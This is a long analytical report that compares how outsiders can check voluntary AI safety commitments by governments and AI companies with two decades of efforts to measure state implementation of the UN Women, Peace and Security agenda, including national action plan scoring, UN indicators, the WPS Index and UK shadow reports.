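# Measuring Whether Voluntary AI Safety Commitments Are Implemented: Lessons from Women, Peace and Security

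## What was promised, and what would count as keeping the promise?

A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company or state can break without legal penalty. Since 2023, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have made many of these commitments, such as promises to test their models for dangerous abilities before release or to hold back a model whose risks they cannot control. Governments have made others at a series of international summits. Because courts do not enforce these promises, outside researchers try to find out whether the companies and governments are keeping them.

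States made comparable promises about women and war a generation earlier. On 31 October 2000 the United Nations Security Council adopted Resolution 1325, asking states to give women a larger part in decisions about war and peace and to protect them better in armed conflict. That resolution and its successors make up the Women, Peace and Security (WPS) agenda. UN bodies, scholars and women's organisations have tried for more than two decades to measure what states did about it, and those who now monitor AI companies face many of the same problems.

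### What the Security Council asked of states

The UN Security Council's *Resolution 1325 (2000)* has eighteen numbered paragraphs, only some of which address member states. The Council urges states to ensure that more women sit at every decision-making level of the institutions that prevent, manage and resolve conflict. It calls on them to supply candidates so that the UN can appoint more women as envoys, invites them to train soldiers and police in the protection and particular needs of women, and stresses their responsibility to prosecute war crimes, including sexual violence. Other paragraphs call on warring parties to protect women and girls from rape and other abuse, or address the UN Secretary-General.

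People who work on the agenda usually sort these requests under four pillars: women's participation in peace and security governance, prevention of gender-based violence, protection of women's rights and safety, and relief and recovery, which concerns women's needs once the fighting stops (Asante and Shepherd, *WPS at 25*, 2025).

The resolution contains no target figure, no deadline for states and no duty on them to report, and these gaps matter as much as its requests to anyone measuring compliance. The Council invited the Secretary-General to carry out a study and asked him to cover progress in his reports, where appropriate, but it did not ask any government to report on its own progress.

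The Council returned to the subject in Resolutions 1820 (2008), 1888 and 1889 (2009) and 1960 (2010), and has passed more since. *Feminist Politics and the Use of Force* treats these four and Resolution 1325 as a set. The legal scholar Santos de Carvalho (2024), in *Under the shadow of legality*, identifies Resolution 1820 as the turning point. From then on, the UN built up an administrative system for implementation, monitoring and reporting, which made the agenda appear to be enforced but left its legal status as unclear as before.

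### Does the resolution bind anyone?

The argument over that status is about Article 25 of the UN Charter, under which member states agree to carry out the Security Council's decisions. Some lawyers hold that Article 25 covers only measures under Chapter VII, which deals with threats to peace and the use of coercion. They say the Council passed Resolution 1325 under Chapter VI, which deals with peaceful settlement, so the resolution is at most "morally binding". Appiagyei-Atua, a law lecturer at the University of Ghana, disagrees. He relies on the International Court of Justice, which said in its Namibia opinion that Article 25 is not confined to enforcement action, and that whether a resolution is binding depends on its wording, the discussions behind it, the Charter provisions it invokes and the surrounding circumstances.

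Appiagyei-Atua counts "decide" and "call upon" as strong language and "urge" and "encourage" as weak, and he correctly finds both kinds in Resolution 1325. But this helps his case less than he supposes, because the Council "calls upon" warring parties to respect the Geneva Conventions and other law that already applied to them, and only "urges" the newer request, more women in decision-making. Some of the scholars Santos de Carvalho surveys take a similar middle position. They hold that the agenda binds states where it repeats existing treaty or customary law, but may well not bind them where it goes further.

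Campaigners tend to treat Resolution 1325 as binding. WILPF UK's *10 things you need to know about Women, Peace and Security* calls the agenda an obligation and not just a suggestion, and the Atlantic Council's *Twenty-five years on, advancing the Women, Peace, and Security agenda* (2025) describes the resolution as "binding international policy". The dispute matters little for measurement, because a government that appoints no women to its peace delegations faces no penalty under the resolution, however it is read. That makes the promise voluntary in the sense used here.

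### The turn to national action plans

By 2004 the Council had evidence of uneven progress. The United Nations' *Day-long Security Council Debate on Issue of Women, Peace, Security* (2004) summarises a report in which Secretary-General Kofi Annan found real advances in policy and training, but no area of peace and security work where staff took gender into account systematically. Much of the work was ad hoc and funded by voluntary contributions. Jean-Marie Guéhenno, the head of UN peacekeeping, told the Council that ten of seventeen peacekeeping operations had full-time gender advisers, whereas in 2000 there had been two such advisers in total. He also said that two of the Secretary-General's 27 special representatives in peace operations were women.

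The Council responded with a statement welcoming national action plans and encouraging states to continue. In these plans, governments describe how they will carry out the WPS agenda at home and abroad. A year later, France told the Council that too many promises remained unkept, that the Council still lacked a "1325 reflex", and that each country should itself implement the resolution, whether or not it was at war. The UN Security Council's *Statement by the President of the Security Council* (2005) then repeated the call for national action plans "or other national level strategies".

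Resolution 1325 addressed everybody, so nobody in particular was responsible for carrying it out. A national plan makes one government responsible for the promise. That government can name a ministry and a budget, and outsiders have a document to check. But the Council was stricter with the UN's own bureaucracy than with states. It only encouraged states to write plans, while it asked the Secretary-General for a UN-wide plan with time lines by October 2005, and then for a yearly review. PeaceWomen's *Security Council Open Debate on Women, Peace and Security, October 2004* describes the UN-wide plan as a way to create accountability.

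### What AI companies and governments promised

The AI promises came much faster. In July 2023 seven companies agreed to eight commitments with the Biden administration, listed in the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Eight more companies joined that September and Apple joined in July 2024, according to Wang, Huang and colleagues' *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025). The G7 group of rich democracies also launched the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023. It produced guiding principles, as MP-IDSA's *India Prepares for February 2026 AI Impact Summit* recounts, and a code of conduct for developers.

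Meanwhile governments began to hold AI summits. Singh's *For People, Planet, and Progress* describes how the agenda drifted from extreme risks at Bletchley Park in England (2023) to company pledges in Seoul (2024), a broader programme in Paris (2025), and then adoption and economic development in New Delhi (2026). The table follows the text in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) for the Seoul terms and The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) for New Delhi. For the September 2026 accord, it relies on the reports by Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*, and Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

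| Pledge | Who signed | What they promised | Reporting or checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| White House commitments, July 2023 | 7 companies, 16 by July 2024 | Eight commitments, including red-teaming (attacking one's own system to find its flaws) and protection of model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) | A public report for each significant new model within scope |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | To identify shared risks from the most capable AI and develop their own policies on them | None |
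| G7 Hiroshima code of conduct, 2023 | No fixed list; G7 governments offer it to AI developers | To assess and reduce risks throughout a system's life | Voluntary reports through the Hiroshima reporting framework |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, 4 more later | To publish a safety framework before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy a model whose severe risks they cannot keep below set thresholds | Public transparency on implementation, with exceptions for security and commercial secrets |
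| New Delhi commitments, February 2026 | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon, Cohere and several Indian developers | To publish aggregate data on how people use AI, and to test models better across languages and cultures | Usage data by the next summit; progress reports expected through the Hiroshima framework |
| White House accord, September 2026 | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Nvidia | Internal controls and board oversight | Independent audits |

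Another set of pledges followed within weeks. *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* (LaCasse, 4 December 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia were among the firms backing the ten Dumfries House Principles, which a British foundation had drafted.

How much anyone can check depends on the detailed terms of the commitments. The 2023 White House promises about particular models applied only to models more powerful overall than anything already on the market, so a company could release a system slightly weaker than its rival's best without having to report on it. For the September signatories, Wang and colleagues note, the White House changed the comparison to the company's own most advanced model. The companies also intended the commitments to last only "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force".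 Fortune (2023) pointed out that some of the pledges called for third-party oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable.

The commitments companies made at Seoul are easier to test. The companies agreed to set thresholds at which a model's risks become intolerable, and an outsider should be able to assess whether a model has crossed one. Yet each company sets its own thresholds, with input from governments "as appropriate", and may change its approach later if it explains why. The New Delhi commitments are more concrete about what companies must publish, but they have little to do with catastrophic harm. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) quotes Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, who complained that people had discussed loss of control and child safety urgently in the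 corridors but left them out of the official outcome.

Duball's headline about the 2026 accord includes the phrase "morally binding", which lawyers had used to play down Resolution 1325. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give the accord legal force.

### From a promise to a change in the world

Implementation is best understood as a chain. A signatory makes a promise, turns it into a written policy, assigns money and staff, and carries out some activity. The activity yields an output, something the signatory produces, such as a plan, a test or a report. The last link is the outcome, the change in the world that the promise was for. An indicator is a defined, checkable fact that serves as evidence for one link, and it is much more useful with a baseline, its value before the commitment took effect. For example, Guéhenno's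 count of gender advisers had a baseline of two in 2000.

For example, the Council asked for more women in decisions about war and peace. The written policy is the national action plan, and at least 110 states have one, according to the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security's *Monitoring Progress on the Women, Peace and Security Agenda*. One measure of resources is the share of development aid that has gender equality as its main aim, which was below 10 percent even at its peak. Activity might mean recruiting women diplomats and officers, and one output would be the list of candidates for envoy posts that the Council asked states to supply. The outcome is who takes part in peace processes. WILPF UK, citing the Secretary-General, reports that in 2023 women made up 26.6 percent of signatories to peace agreements, but only 13.7 percent of mediators and fewer than one in ten negotiators.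 A further outcome is lasting peace, since the Council's stated reason for wanting women to take part was that their participation can contribute to it.

For the Seoul promise not to deploy a model whose risks stay above the threshold, the written policy is a safety framework, in which a company publishes which AI capabilities it treats as dangerous and what it will do when a model reaches them. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* at one point counted twelve companies with such a policy, when twenty had signed the promise. The companies promised only "sufficient" resources. The activity is testing, during training and before release, and the outputs are test results and a decision to release, delay or withhold the model.

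The outcome is that a severe harm does not happen, which is hard to measure. A year without a catastrophe could mean that the thresholds worked, that the model was never dangerous, or that the company ignored its thresholds and was lucky.

A signatory can stop partway along the chain and still appear active. Symbolic compliance means meeting the visible form of a commitment without changing the conduct it was meant to change. For example, a government publishes a plan but gives it no budget, or a company publishes a framework that has no influence on its release decisions. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can create the illusion of significant action by a company that has changed nothing. The early links in the chain are the easiest to fake because they are documents, which are also what outsiders can most easily see.

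### Conduct, cause and effect

People discussing whether a promise "worked" often treat three questions as one: whether the signatory did what it said it would, whether it did so because of the promise, and whether doing so reduced the harm. Each question needs its own evidence, and the answers can differ.

Conduct is the easiest to establish, at least where the signatory leaves public evidence. Wang and colleagues broke the eight White House commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for company documents that satisfied each one. A zero means they did not find enough public evidence. The company may still have met the commitment privately, particularly on security, where it has reasons not to disclose what it does.

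It is harder to show that a commitment caused a change, because one has to know what the signatory would have done anyway. According to METR, several AI companies began publishing safety policies in September 2023, eight months before Seoul. The Seoul commitments cannot have caused those early policies, though they may have kept companies from dropping them or pushed others to follow. The same problem arises with WPS. Appiagyei-Atua cites the legal scholar Cora True-Frost's finding that about four percent of Security Council resolutions mentioned women, girls or gender in the years before Resolution 1325, and over 25 percent in later years. That is a large change with a proper baseline, and it is consistent with the resolution having mattered, but also with attention to women's rights having risen through the 1990s and led to both the resolution and its successors. Wang and colleagues suggest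 that companies should publish a report six months after signing, partly to show whether they made any changes they would not have made otherwise.

Keeping the promise could also mean reducing the harm itself. In his 2004 report, Annan called impact on the ground the "real test", and the Council's debate that year shows why. Guéhenno welcomed the spread of gender advisers, but he also reported some 70 allegations of sexual exploitation and abuse against UN peacekeepers in 2004 in a single Congolese town, Bunia. Even that figure needs careful reading, because more allegations can mean either more abuse or more victims with someone to tell.

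### Why compare the two

States have had a quarter of a century to keep, abandon or gradually neglect their WPS commitments, so researchers can study what happened after the initial enthusiasm passed. AI monitors do not yet have such a long record to study. Enforcement of the WPS agenda was weak throughout. Governments mostly reported on their own progress, much as AI companies now do, and organised groups outside government learned to check those reports and publish their own. States differ from companies in ways that limit the comparison, but these conditions are similar enough to make the WPS experience worth studying.

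The two bodies of research have developed largely separately. Wang and colleagues modelled their scoring on the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an earlier scorecard for AI companies, while Asante and Shepherd mostly cite work from feminist international relations and peacebuilding studies. Researchers in both fields ask how to tell a plan from a change in behaviour, and WPS researchers have been doing so for much longer.

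## How was implementation of the WPS agenda measured?

States' implementation of Resolution 1325 can be measured from their national action plans, which most governments publish, or from evidence outside the plans, such as who negotiated peace agreements, what peacekeeping missions reported, and how many women suffered sexual violence. Academics mostly scored the plans. The UN tried to measure some of what happened outside them with 26 global indicators that it drew up in 2010.

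### Scoring the plans

In 2008 a master's student, Gumru, compared the 11 plans that existed against 20 criteria. Miller, Pournik and Swaine (2014), in *Women in Peace and Security through United Nations Security Resolution 1325*, kept 13 of the criteria and applied them to about 40 plans. They rated nine elements of each plan, such as the timeline, budget and reporting arrangements, by whether the government did not mention the element, mentioned it without details, or gave specifics.

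Hamilton, Naam and Shepherd (2020), in *Twenty Years of Women, Peace and Security National Action Plans*, used a finer scale and a much larger set of plans. They collected 128 plans from 81 countries and territories that were public in August 2019, and commissioned translations of those not available in English. Some governments had published as many as four, so they also analysed the latest plan from each and called these 81 the "current" plans. Not all of these were still in force in August 2019, since Burundi's covered only 2012 to 2016.

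Researchers recorded each document's year, region and lead ministry, and used software to count words such as "prevention" and "participation". Then they went through each plan and gave it three scores from 0 to 5.

| Score | Budget | Monitoring and evaluation | Civil society's part in writing the plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No mention | No mention | None |
| 1 | A mention without specifics, for example that ministries will use existing budgets | A statement that monitoring matters, with nothing on how it will happen | A mention, such as a thank-you on the acknowledgements page |
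| 2 | An admission that the plan needs its own budget, but no budget | Some activities, dates or responsible bodies, in little detail | "Consultation", with no explanation of what that meant |
| 3 | One overall total | Activities and responsible bodies in broad terms, with the end of the plan as the only deadline | A clear role, such as a seat on a steering committee |
| 4 | An amount for each section | Two of these three: specific activities with measurable outcomes, timeframes, responsible bodies | Comments on a draft, or extensive input |
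| 5 | An amount for each activity | All three | Joint authorship |

Hamilton and colleagues publish totals and averages, not a score for each plan, but they describe Burundi's plan in enough detail for a reader to apply the scales to it. Its drafters split each broad objective into expected results and then into activities. Every activity has a responsible ministry, an indicator and a deadline to the nearest quarter. For instance, the government was to create a pool of educators on leadership and conflict management in the second quarter of 2012. The plan looks like a 5 for monitoring. However, one indicator, "number of training sessions organised", has no target number, so a strict coder could decide that it is not a measurable outcome and give the plan a 4.

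The budget is easier to score. Hamilton and colleagues group Burundi's plan with Cameroon's, which gives an amount for each activity, and that earns a 5. They also rate Burundi's treatment of civil society highly, though whether it deserves a 4 or a 5 depends on whether outside groups commented on the text or helped to write it. Burundi therefore gets at least 13 points out of 15. But its government did not have the money and was still looking for "financial technical partners" to pay for the activities. The budget scale measures how precisely a government has costed its promises, so a government can score a 5 without having the money to keep them.

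Hamilton and colleagues acknowledge that the scoring also depends on judgement, and they do not report using a second coder. Miller and colleagues had one person code all the plans they studied and an assistant cross-check most of them.

### What the scores showed

Funding was by far the weakest part of the plans. Hamilton and colleagues found that the average budget score stayed below 1.5 out of 5, and that most plans contained little or nothing about how the government would pay for its activities. Six years earlier, Miller and colleagues had also found that fewer than 5 percent of the plans they studied gave specifics on funding, while more than 80 percent assigned roles and set up reporting.

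Each team looked for something different, so these figures should not be joined into a trend. Hamilton and colleagues, for example, singled out Rwanda's first plan for giving an amount for every activity. Miller and colleagues praised the same plan's timetable, but named only the Dutch and Serbian plans as giving specifics on funding. Miller and colleagues seem to have looked for the source of the money, and Hamilton and colleagues for the amount. Serbia's plan passed Miller and colleagues' test by stating only that the finance ministry would provide for other ministries according to need.

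In Hamilton and colleagues' own data, the trend in budget scores is unclear. Across all 128 documents, scores rose slightly over time, but among the current plans they fell, most clearly after 2014. Part of that fall may reflect differences between countries rather than changes over time. A plan from 2012 counts as current only if the government had not replaced it by 2019, and the older plans that remain include those of Burkina Faso, Burundi and The Gambia, which had detailed budgets.

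What governments did when they wrote a second or third plan is better evidence, and it is not encouraging:

- Rwanda's second plan has no detailed budget at all.
- The Democratic Republic of the Congo replaced a line-by-line costing with a vague reference to a trust fund.
- The Netherlands quantified money and working hours in its second plan, and in its third promised only that the foreign ministry would allocate an annual budget.
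- The United Kingdom named specific pools of money in its third plan, and in its fourth told departments to pay for the work from their core budgets.

By contrast, most plans scored 3 or more on monitoring, the average for current plans was slightly above 3, and scores improved markedly over time. Miller and colleagues saw the same pattern in the nine countries that had revised their plans by 2013, all of them in Western Europe. These governments raised the overall share of elements they specified from 35 to 51 percent, with the largest gains in indicators and reporting. A likely reason is that adding a table of indicators takes very little effort, whereas a budget line needs the agreement of whoever controls the money.

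Civil society scores roughly doubled over the period but from a low base, and most current plans mention outside groups only in passing. The Dutch government involved them the most in 2016, when it wrote its third plan jointly with more than 50 organisations and shared coordination with their umbrella body. Timor-Leste's government also drafted its plan jointly with civil society groups and expected them to monitor it and write shadow reports, but the plan contains very little about a budget. Hamilton and colleagues object that governments keep expecting civil society groups to do such work for free.

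Miller and colleagues suspected that involving outside groups made a plan more precise. Plans that named the groups involved in drafting specified 62 percent of the nine elements, and plans that did not mention civil society in drafting specified 36 percent. But civil society's part in drafting is itself one of the nine elements, so the first group of plans includes it by definition and the second lacks it. Without that element, the figures are 58 and 40 percent, which narrows the gap from 26 percentage points to 18. The remaining gap could also mean that governments that take the agenda seriously both involve outside groups and write more precise plans.

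The word counts are the roughest of these measures. Participation was the most prominent of the three pillars Hamilton and colleagues counted, and from 2016 "prevention" appeared more often than "protection". They caution that "prevention" may mean preventing wars or preventing sexual violence during them, and the counts don't distinguish between these meanings.

### How many states have a plan, and how many plans have lapsed

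Hamilton and colleagues counted 82 states that had released a plan by August 2019. *Implementing Women, Peace and Security* (George, Koppell and colleagues, 2025) reports 112 UN member states in June 2025, or 58 percent of the membership. The United Nations (2025) counted 113 countries and territories a month later, up from 19 in 2010. Hamilton and colleagues' list includes Bougainville, Kosovo and Palestine, which are not UN member states, so adoption among member states grew slightly faster than the rise from 82 to 112 suggests.

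A count of states that have ever adopted a plan can only rise. It still includes Afghanistan, which adopted a plan in 2015 to last until 2022, even though the Taliban took power in 2021. George and colleagues report that about 30 percent of plans are out of date, meaning they expired in 2022 or before. If that is a share of the 112 states, around 34 of them had a plan that expired at least two years before the count. The cut-off leaves out plans that lapsed in 2023 or 2024. Sixty-two of the states have written one plan and 50 have written more than one, including two that are on their fifth. Writing another plan is at least a sign that somebody in government went back to the document.

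### What makes a plan "high-impact"

People who advise governments on these plans have proposed criteria for "high-impact" ones, and these are broadly the things that Hamilton and colleagues scored. The first is inclusive design, in which ministries, civil society groups and other stakeholders take part in both writing the plan and carrying it out. Another is funding, with a specific allocation from a predictable source and a way to track the spending. A plan also needs a monitoring framework, with somebody responsible for running it and a procedure for when the government misses an indicator.

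The remaining criterion is political will. Jacevic, a specialist on the plans whom Hamilton and colleagues cite, takes it to mean that the important ministries see the value of the plan, are committed to its progress and act on it. None of the three scales covers this, and a scale probably could not, because coders have only the document. The budget is probably the closest the text comes to evidence of political will.

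Another indicator is which ministry leads the plan. Foreign ministries and ministries for women led most of the plans. In Africa and the Middle East the lead was usually a ministry for women, while in Europe and the Americas it was usually the foreign ministry or several departments together. Swaine argues that the women's ministry in many conflict-affected countries lacks the money and standing to interest the rest of the government. Foreign ministries have more influence, but they tend to treat the agenda as something for other countries.

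More detail does not always make a plan better. The Dutch government concluded that its first plan, with 19 goals and 72 activities, had tried to do too much. In its second plan, it argued that a fixed list of actions for four years could be restrictive in places that change quickly. Miller and colleagues accept this point and warn that a specific plan does not reliably lead to better implementation. Hamilton and colleagues write that even a plan with top marks on all their scales is "irrelevant if it is not actually implemented".

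### The 26 global indicators

The UN's system-wide plan for 2008 and 2009 covered almost 1,000 activities by 32 UN bodies. The United Nations (2010) reviewed an evaluation of the plan and concluded that the plan had served mainly to list activities. Four in five submissions from UN bodies were incomplete, and only one staff member in the office responsible for coordinating the plan worked on women, peace and security.

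In October 2009 the Security Council passed Resolution 1889, which gave the Secretary-General six months to propose indicators for tracking Resolution 1325 worldwide. The United Nations' *Women and peace and security* (2010) describes how a working group of 15 UN bodies, with the UN's development fund for women as technical lead, developed the indicators. The group first collected more than 2,500 indicators already in use by UN bodies, governments and other organisations. It cut these to a shortlist, consulted governments and civil society, and arrived at 26, sorted under the agenda's four pillars. The Council took note of them in April 2010 and asked for further work. After more consultations with governments, the Secretary-General presented a revised set that September.

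In the April version, the working group labelled each of the 26 indicators by what it measures. It labelled at least 15 as measuring outputs, such as whether peacekeeping missions report on violations of women's rights. It labelled five as measuring outcomes, including women's share of negotiators and mediators, and four as measuring "impact", meaning the most downstream effects. Some labels overstate what the indicator measures. For example, one "impact" indicator is the percentage of peace agreements with provisions on the security and status of women, which only measures what the agreements say.

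The working group also graded the indicators from A to F by how hard it would be to get the data. Group A, for which the UN already collected the information, includes women in senior UN posts, women in parliaments, maternal mortality and school enrolment. Only two indicators fell into group F, which needs new surveys and careful technical development: the incidence of sexual violence in conflict-affected countries and an index of women's and girls' physical security. These two most directly measured the harm that the resolution was about, but nobody yet had the data for them. For the other "impact" measures, the UN could use the text of peace agreements and figures on maternal mortality and school enrolment, but those figures depend on a great deal besides Resolution 1325.

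UN bodies agreed to report every year on 20 of the revised indicators, if they had the staff and money. Reporting on the rest was left mainly to governments, as "voluntary inputs". These indicators include how common sexual violence is, whether national laws protect women's rights, how many women serve in the army, police and courts, and what happens to reported cases of sexual violence. An outsider would most want to check what governments say on these subjects, but the UN let each government decide whether to report on them at all.

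The United Nations set an ambitious timetable, expecting 18 indicators to be ready within 18 months and all but the two survey-based ones within three years. Preparation for the surveys would itself take three to four years. The United Nations (2011) records that in October 2010 the Council asked the Secretary-General to use the indicators in country reports "as appropriate". Miller and colleagues (2014) found that reporting was growing only gradually, and that some member states did not think the Council should monitor implementation in this way. PeaceWomen's *Indicators & Monitoring* describes the set as "partially populated" with data, without listing the gaps. The two survey-based indicators were the most likely to remain without data. The Global Observatory, a policy website, adds that figures on small arms and military recruitment, which two of the other state-reported indicators need,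 are difficult but not impossible to obtain.

### Two indicators worked through

Indicator 10 looks as simple as an indicator can be. In its revised form it is the percentage of UN field missions that have a senior gender expert:

missions with a senior gender expert ÷ all field missions × 100

The figures come from the UN's own staffing records. Guéhenno reports gender advisers in ten of 17 operations in 2004, or 59 percent. For 2009, the United Nations reports them in 13 of 34 missions, or 38 percent. The percentages have different denominators, so the fall does not necessarily mean that the UN had gone backwards.

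It probably had not. The 2004 figure covers only peacekeeping operations, while the 2009 figure adds special political missions, which doubled the denominator. The numerator is also open to argument, even though this was one of the easier indicators to measure. Six more missions in 2009 had a "focal point", an employee who handled gender issues on top of another job. Counting them raises the 2009 figure to 19 of 34, or 56 percent. Counting only senior advisers, as the indicator requires, may lower it below 38 percent, because the UN does not say how many of the 13 were senior.

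The measure of sexual violence raises a deeper problem. In April 2010 the working group proposed to measure incidence, meaning the number of cases in a given period relative to the population at risk. By September the UN had replaced this with prevalence:

people who have ever been a victim of sexual violence ÷ total relevant population × 100

The data would come from a survey run by the member state. Suppose a survey of 10,000 women finds 1,500 who have ever been victims, 200 of them attacked in the past year. Prevalence, the share who have ever been victims, is 15 percent, and the share attacked in the past year is 2 percent. If the violence then stops completely, a year later the share attacked in the past year is zero, but prevalence is still about 15 percent because the women attacked earlier are still in the population. Prevalence is useful for estimating how many survivors need care,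 and a sudden jump in it would be a warning of atrocities. But even if a government perfectly kept its promise to protect women, prevalence would take many years to reflect that.

### The WPS Index

In 2017 the Georgetown Institute for Women, Peace and Security (GIWPS) and the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) launched the WPS Index, a composite index that puts several statistics on a common scale and combines them into one score, so that countries can be ranked. The first edition covered 153 countries and used 11 indicators of women's inclusion, justice and security. The fourth edition, *Women, Peace, and Security Index 2023/24*, ranks 177 countries and economies. GIWPS and PRIO recommend the index as a way to "hold governments accountable for their promises".

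The index is poorly suited to measuring implementation because it measures women's status. A rich country at peace will rank high even if its government has done nothing to act on Resolution 1325. A poor country at war may rank near the bottom while its government is trying hard to bring women into the peace talks. The score does not show whether a state has a plan, has funded it or has carried it out, and a rise in the score could be due to economic growth or a ceasefire.

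Soon after the launch, *How not to make WPS count* (London School of Economics, 2018) argued that the index "may not actually be a WPS Index at all", since it captures only part of the agenda, and called the resulting ranking "somewhat unsurprising". The Global Observatory criticised the index for measuring conflict only by battle deaths. Most people who die in battle are male combatants, so this measure captures little of what surviving women go through, and it misses countries where criminals kill as many people as a war would.

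GIWPS's *Measuring Women, Peace and Security* replies that the index is imperfect, "not least because of data constraints", and points out that one critic, Goetz, had called it a great improvement on earlier indices of gender equality. Both sides have a point. The index is a reasonable summary of how women are doing in 177 places, and its makers could publish it repeatedly because they chose statistics that exist for most countries. The UN's indicators stay much closer to the promises, but this left gaps in the data.

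### The case against counting

Some of the strongest doubts about measurement come from researchers who did it. Hamilton and colleagues, who scored 128 plans, warn that indicators can be manipulated to produce "predetermined results", and that a preference for concrete, measurable results can push out more ambitious aims. Miller and colleagues describe the "bureaucratization" of the agenda. They argue that Resolution 1325 was supposed to change who holds power over war and peace, but that short plans with numerical indicators lead governments to add some activities for women to otherwise unchanged systems.

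A government that writes its own plan also chooses its own targets, which gives it an incentive to choose ones it is sure to meet. Ukraine's 2016 plan shows how this could happen even in a careful document. To prevent and combat violence against women, the government set targets of one new legislative act a year, a set of materials in most years, and 268 campaigns over five years, from 53 in 2016 to 56 in 2020. Hamilton and colleagues praise this as an improvement on Burundi's open-ended "number of training sessions", and it is easier to check. But the government decides how many campaigns to hold, and it could hold all 268 without preventing any violence.

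The UN's indicators changed in the same direction within a few months. In April 2010, indicator 20 was the percentage of courts equipped to try violations of women's rights with proper attention to victims' safety, including witness protection and closed hearings. By September, it was hours of training per person for decision-makers in the justice and security sector. The UN explained that it had narrowed or simplified some indicators to make them more measurable. Hours of training are easy to count, but a judge can complete many of them while witnesses in the same court remain unprotected.

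Defenders of indicators answer that having none was worse. The United Nations reported that ten years after Resolution 1325, nobody could properly assess progress because there were no baselines or agreed measures. It presented the indicators as an addition to analytical reporting, not a substitute for it, and about a third of the revised set is qualitative. Miller and colleagues worry about bureaucracy, but concede that governments work through bureaucracies and that officials act on specific, practical targets. They propose measuring results instead of activities. George and colleagues want more measures, both numerical and qualitative, that mean something to people in the places concerned.

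The critics make a stronger case against the indicators that governments and the UN chose than against indicators in general. Hamilton and colleagues asked the same question of every plan, so they could show that the British, Dutch, Congolese and Rwandan governments had all become vaguer about funding. Without a common scale, each plan would have looked like a new commitment.

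## What do shadow reports add to official ones?

Scoring a national action plan shows what a government wrote down. Most people have to rely on the government's own progress reports to find out what it did afterwards. In a shadow report, groups outside government publish their own assessment of how the government carried out the plan. The practice comes from human rights treaties, where campaigners send their report to a UN committee that also reads the state's report and questions its officials. Resolution 1325 has no such committee of its own, so groups that write shadow reports on national action plans have to find their own audience.

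### How campaigners put one together

In the United Kingdom, Gender Action for Peace and Security (GAPS), a network of civil society organisations that work on the WPS agenda, has published a shadow report every year since 2011. Member organisations write about the subjects and countries they know, so the report doesn't necessarily reflect every member's views. GAPS reviews the plan objective by objective, without giving grades, and ends each part with recommendations.

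Its evidence comes from government documents, meetings with officials, and what members and their partners see when they run projects or apply for money. These first-hand accounts are the hardest to get elsewhere. In GAPS's *Assessing UK Government Action on Women, Peace and Security in 2024* (July 2025), members describe a 2023 offer of funding to support women's participation in peace processes. Recipients had to spend 60 percent of the money in the first three months, which forced small women's groups to drop other work. Members also report that the Foreign Office consulted selected organisations on Yemen, Myanmar and Sudan but never told them what it did with their answers. An official report might well list the grant and the consultations as achievements.

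GAPS waits for the government to report first, so it can respond to specific claims. In 2025 its report came out a month after the official one. In 2013, Australian groups assessed their government's plan before the government had issued any progress report, so they had to work from what officials told them at a one-day meeting.

### Britain's missing baseline

In the UK's fifth national action plan, which runs from 2023 to 2027, the government promised a baseline study in the first year, a monitoring framework, a midpoint review and a final evaluation. GAPS found in July 2025 that the government had published neither the baseline nor the framework, and had paused work on both. The ministerial board meant to oversee the plan had never met, and the government had replaced its yearly report to Parliament with a promise to report every two years. GAPS accepted that the July 2024 general election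 explained some of the delay, but said the new government had made no progress since.

The UK Government's *Women, Peace and Security National Action Plan, report to Parliament* (2025) is mostly a list of activities. For example, a British-funded project in the Bangsamoro region of the Philippines supported 550 women leaders and 187 women's associations. Several of these women took steps to run for office in May 2025, which the government calls "clear evidence" of greater confidence and political engagement. This may be true, but readers would need to know how many such women had stood in earlier elections, and the government gives no figure.

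GAPS complained that the official report was "largely descriptive and focused on activities rather than outcomes". This is a little harsh, because the government also credits its funding with contributing to outcomes, namely three convictions for sexual violence in conflict and a Ukrainian law that protects victims. But it does not show how much the funding contributed to them. The complaint about reporting every two years also needs a qualification, since the June 2025 report covered a single year and the longer gap had not yet occurred.

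Shadow reports contain mistakes too. GAPS cites the official report for the claim that sexual violence in conflict more than doubled in 2024. In that report's introduction, the government says that UN-verified cases rose by 50 percent in 2023 and that the proportion of women killed in conflict doubled. GAPS seems to have mixed up the two figures. UN figures that MPs later cited show that documented cases rose by 87 percent between 2022 and 2024, so they did not double even over two years.

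### What MPs found out

The House of Commons International Development Committee, which scrutinises aid policy, heard from GAPS's director, Eva Tabbasam, during an inquiry. In *Peace under pressure* (2026), published in March, MPs cited GAPS's shadow report and agreed with its main findings on monitoring. They called the lack of a working framework "not a technical issue but a practical barrier to accountability".

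The inquiry also revealed facts that GAPS had not been able to establish. The Foreign Office told MPs that it had finished the baseline study but would keep it internal. Ministers had reported that 94 percent of the plan's commitments were "in progress" in December 2024, but that label could cover anything from a first meeting to a nearly finished programme. The armed forces minister, asked about the impact of British programmes, admitted that "we can't put our finger on the specific data".

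The committee's agreement with GAPS is only partly independent confirmation. MPs relied on the shadow report for their point about the oversight board, though they added that the government had given no indication that the board had met since the election. Another minister, Stephen Doughty, had cited the board in July 2025 as part of a "robust" system of accountability. But ministers and officials, who had no reason to exaggerate the problem, confirmed what GAPS said about the baseline and the missing data.

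The International Development Committee published the government's reply in June 2026. The table sets it beside what GAPS had reported eleven months earlier.

| What GAPS reported in July 2025 | Position in June 2026 |
|---|---|
| The government had not published a monitoring framework | The government agreed that it should publish one, but gave no date |
| The government had not published the baseline study | The study was complete, but the government would not release it |
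| The ministerial board had never met | The government promised to review how it oversees the plan |
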